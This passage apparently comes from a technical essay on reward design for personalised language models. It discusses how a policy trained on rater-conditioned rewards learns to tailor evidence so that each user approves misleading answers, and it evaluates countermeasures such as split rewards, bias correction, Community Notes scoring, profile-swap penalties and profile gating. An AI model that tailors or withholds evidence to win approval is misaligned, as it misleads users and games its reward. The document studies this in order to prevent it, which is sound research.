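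The leak matters much less when the common standard scores one passage clearly higher. If $f$ scores the statistics 1 higher, then at $\lambda = 0.2$ the two groups see them 99.8 and 98.2 per cent of the time. Splitting the reward therefore gives the least protection when several passages are true, relevant and about equally good, which is also when the policy has the most freedom to choose between them.

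Training in two stages would remove most of the reward for tailoring evidence. The first stage selects the quotations and is rewarded only by $f$. The second writes the explanation around those fixed quotations and is rewarded by $s_u$. This is feasible for answers supported by quotations because a program can check that the quotations have not changed. But the second stage can still put an unwelcome quotation in the last line or surround it with reassurance, and Rahman and colleagues' stock-advice experiment showed that emphasis alone can influence a decision.

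Developers already combine separate rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a model with one reward fitted to users' "love" reactions, a second fitted to expert annotators' judgements of helpfulness, and a third for safety. The love reactions clustered in areas such as personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, which suggests that they measured warmth more than accuracy. However, Meta divided the reward by the source of the judgements, and each reward scored whole responses, so the love reward could still influence which evidence the model chose.

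Developers may also be able to measure warmth and independence of judgement separately. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that a user's details affect the two differently. One of its tests gives a model a multiple-choice question along with a user's strong belief in a wrong answer, first without a persona and then with one. A developer could run the same test on a policy trained with a split reward to see whether $s_u$ had begun to affect its answers to factual questions.

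The choice of $f$ matters as much as the split. If $f$ is the approval of a random rater, the policy can still mislead every rater in the same way. On questions with known answers, $f$ could instead reward evidence that leads a random rater to judge the answer correctly. Honest evidence would then score 100 per cent in the half-and-half pool, compared with 82.5 per cent for the best public rule. Misleading evidence, whether tailored or shared, would not raise the policy's reward.

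### Subtracting a rater's known bias

Developers normally use a rater-conditioned reward model to serve each person, but they could also use it to correct her scores.

The earlier formula gives the probability of approval as $\sigma(L + b_u)$, so taking log odds and subtracting the fitted user variable $b_u$ leaves $L$, the strength of the evidence. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, a sceptical rater and a credulous rater approve it at different rates, but its corrected score is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, for both. The developer does not need to know whether a low $b_u$ reflects doubt or strictness, because the correction is the same in either case.

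When raters favour opposite evidence, the developer has to remove the part of the score that depends on how well the passage matches the rater, as well as subtracting one number per rater. Subtraction alone would change all of a rater's scores by the same amount, so her favourite passage would still score highest.

Community Notes does this with real ratings. It is a system on the social network X in which volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core, which predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

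$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u\, f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, and $f_u f_n$ captures how well the note fits her viewpoint. The system uses the remaining term, $i_n$, as the note's helpfulness score.

Suppose 80 per cent of raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the other 20 per cent have a viewpoint of −1. Both camps have average leniency, and $\mu = 0.4$.

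| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint $f_n$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rating from the first camp | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Rating from the second camp | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Average rating | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness score $i_n$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Note A wins on average because the larger camp loves it, but Note B has the higher helpfulness score because both camps like it.

The result depends on where zero is on the viewpoint scale. In the table, zero is halfway between the camps. If it were at the average rater's viewpoint instead, the camps would be at +0.4 and −1.6. The formula would predict exactly the same ratings, but Note A's score would rise to 0.34, above Note B's. So the ratings alone do not determine what counts as bias. Community Notes resolves this by fitting the formula so that viewpoints explain as much of the variation in ratings as possible. Only notes with wide appeal then get a high score.

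### Approval from raters who usually disagree

A developer could use this score as the reward. Li and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a note, and the system would combine the predictions into an expected helpfulness score. The method needs a rater-conditioned reward model, but it rewards the policy for notes that different types of people agree are helpful.

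Li and colleagues warn that if helpfulness ratings do not track accuracy perfectly, a model could learn to write notes that are broadly persuasive but false. They also warn that models could settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest rewarding some variety as well.

A version of the idea was in use by 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated note writer that uses two language models, one of them further trained on Community Notes data. For each post, it samples up to three notes from each model and keeps the one that another model, fitted to past ratings, predicts people will find most helpful. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that the community rated helpful enough to show, while using 22 per cent of raters' judgements.

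Those figures show that ratings from people who disagree can guide a large working system. How much the special training contributed is unclear, because the writer also filters its drafts and deletes notes that are doing badly. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes themselves, and they measure success by the community's rating, not accuracy.

A smaller field test was less favourable to AI-written notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13 per cent of notes written by a language model reached helpful status, compared with 18 per cent of human notes. Only 1.1 per cent of the model's notes were rated unhelpful, compared with 4.1 per cent of human notes. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model's notes were posted later and collected fewer ratings, which the scoring system penalises.

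Neither study tests tailoring, because a Community Note is public and every reader sees the same text. To get the same protection for private answers, a developer would have to show both camps the same evidence. In the bus timetable example, each rater approves the answer when she sees the quotation chosen for her. A score that combined their approvals would therefore be highest for the mixed reports, where both raters are wrong. If both have to judge the sentence about Route 4, the evening rater rejects it and the score falls.

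### Penalising changes under a profile swap

The developer can also use the rater-swap test in training. The policy answers each question twice, with a different profile each time, and the developer subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with $D$, the distance between the two mixtures of evidence.

The penalty needed depends on how much tailoring raises approval. In the half-and-half pool, 70 per cent of answers are wrong and half the raters are credulous, so each extra point of misleading evidence for credulous raters adds 0.35 points of mean approval. If $D$ covers wrong answers only, a penalty of $\kappa D$ removes the tailoring completely when $\kappa$ is above 0.35 and has no effect when it is below. With a squared penalty, $\kappa D^2$, the policy settles at $D = 0.35/(2\kappa)$ once $\kappa$ is large enough to have any effect. At $\kappa = 1$ the gap is 17.5 points instead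 of 42, and no finite $\kappa$ brings it to zero.

Experiments by Demir and colleagues show that the penalty's effect depends heavily on what it compares. Ordinary reinforcement learning made their model more helpful but also increased the differences between its responses to paired prompts. A penalty on differences in the model's next-word probabilities worked well on multiple-choice tests, but in longer answers the model inserted short phrases about race or gender and the paired responses diverged.

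Another method penalised differences in average reward between the two prompts. This penalty would miss tailored evidence altogether. In the migraine example at $\lambda = 1$, the tailored policy earns an average reward of 0.76 from both groups, so the penalty would be zero.

The most successful of the four methods scores both sets of responses under the same prompt. The equivalent for evidence is to have the same rater judge what each group received. A rater who favours statistics gives her own group's evidence an average of 0.76 and the other group's −0.76, a gap of 1.52 that training can penalise. In the experiment, this method had the best scores for open-ended answers and lost little helpfulness. But all four methods only slowed the growth of bias, and none kept the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning. The experiment also dealt with race and gender, which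 a program can swap by changing a few words, whereas swapping a user's beliefs may mean rewriting a whole conversation.

Whoever builds the pairs must decide which differences should be allowed. One useful rule comes from *SWAY* (2026), a method for measuring sycophancy, which changes only how certain the user sounds and keeps the factual content constant, so that a model is free to respond to new information. Demir and colleagues label each pair by whether the difference matters to the right answer. If it does, the label must cite the specific content that should change. Applying the penalty only where the difference is irrelevant preserved the quality of the other answers. They accept that the labels involve contestable judgements.

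A policy can also be consistent without being honest. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models for self-consistency, treats sycophancy as a failure to give the same answer when only the user's preference changes. It also cites evidence that such training can make sycophancy worse in models built to study it. A policy can bring $D$ to zero by giving everyone the weak evidence, so the penalty needs to be combined with a good standard for evidence.

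### Limiting what the policy knows about the user

The last design restricts which parts of the user's profile the policy can see when it selects evidence. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) took queries that had already produced sycophantic answers and reversed the preference stated in the user's profile, and 94.8 per cent of responses flipped to the opposite side. Because the sample was selected for sycophancy, the figure is not a general rate, but it suggests that stated preferences were the main cause of the sycophancy in those cases. A developer could let the policy use facts such as a pregnancy or a kidney condition when it selects evidence, and withhold the user's opinions until it writes the explanation.

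Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest gating profiles, or leaving them out, when a question calls for factual correction. They did not test this, and it has limits. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who sounded closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent for users who sounded open to it. Past conversations also had an effect, so a gate would have to cover them too.

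Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about one person's data. *Differentially Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds it to the persuasion model by giving the sender a database and requiring that a change to one person's record not change the probability of any signal by more than a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. This protects the people in the database, who may not be the people being persuaded. In the paper's main example, an advertising platform uses data about its users to persuade advertisers to buy space, and the constraint protects only the users. Applied to a trial report, it would protect the patients in the trial but still let the policy tailor its quotations to the reader.

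To protect the rater, the constraint has to apply to her profile:

$$P(e\mid x,a,t) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(e\mid x,a,t')$$

for every piece of evidence $e$ and every pair of profiles $t$ and $t'$. This is a stricter relative of the rater-swap measure. In the half-and-half pool, where sceptics see convincing evidence for 25 per cent of wrong answers, $\epsilon = 0.1$ would allow credulous raters to see it for at most 27.6 per cent, instead of 67.

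One way to guarantee this is to give the policy a noisy profile that is right with probability $a$, where $a/(1-a) = e^{\epsilon}$. Tailoring increases the expected reward in this pool only if $a$ exceeds 0.62, so the policy would do best to ignore the profile when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.49. This assumes that raters can see how strong the evidence is and that the prompt and conversation reveal nothing more about the rater. If raters can't judge the strength of the evidence, even a slightly informative profile helps the policy earn more reward. If the prompt or conversation reveals more about the rater, the method can fail, as can simply hiding the profile.

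### Whether common standards override minorities

Several of these designs replace the user's judgement with that of a pool of raters, which can work badly for users who are unlike most of the pool. In the pool that is 70 per cent credulous, choosing a rater at random restores the public rule of $q = 2/3$, so sceptics do not get the better evidence that tailoring would have given them.

The developer can prevent this by choosing how to sample raters. If sceptics make up at least 38 per cent of the draws, whatever their share of the users, the best rule returns to $q = 0.25$. The developer can identify sceptics using only the fitted $b_u$, which records how much evidence each person needs.

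Random raters may also undervalue facts that only a minority of people need. A rater may see no value in a sentence about kidney disease, even though it is the most important one for a patient who has it. The remedy is to include the patient's condition in the question that raters see, along with any doubt the patient has stated.

A minority may also know something that the majority does not. Suppose a tenth of raters are pharmacists who recognise that a quotation comes from a discredited trial, and everyone else finds it convincing. An average gives the pharmacists a tenth of the weight. The Community Notes formula, with its zero halfway between the pharmacists and the other raters, gives them half. But it would give the same weight to a tenth of raters who rejected sound evidence about vaccines. The developer cannot tell the informed minority from the mistaken one by ratings alone, and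 would have to test both on questions with known answers before deciding how much their disagreement should count.
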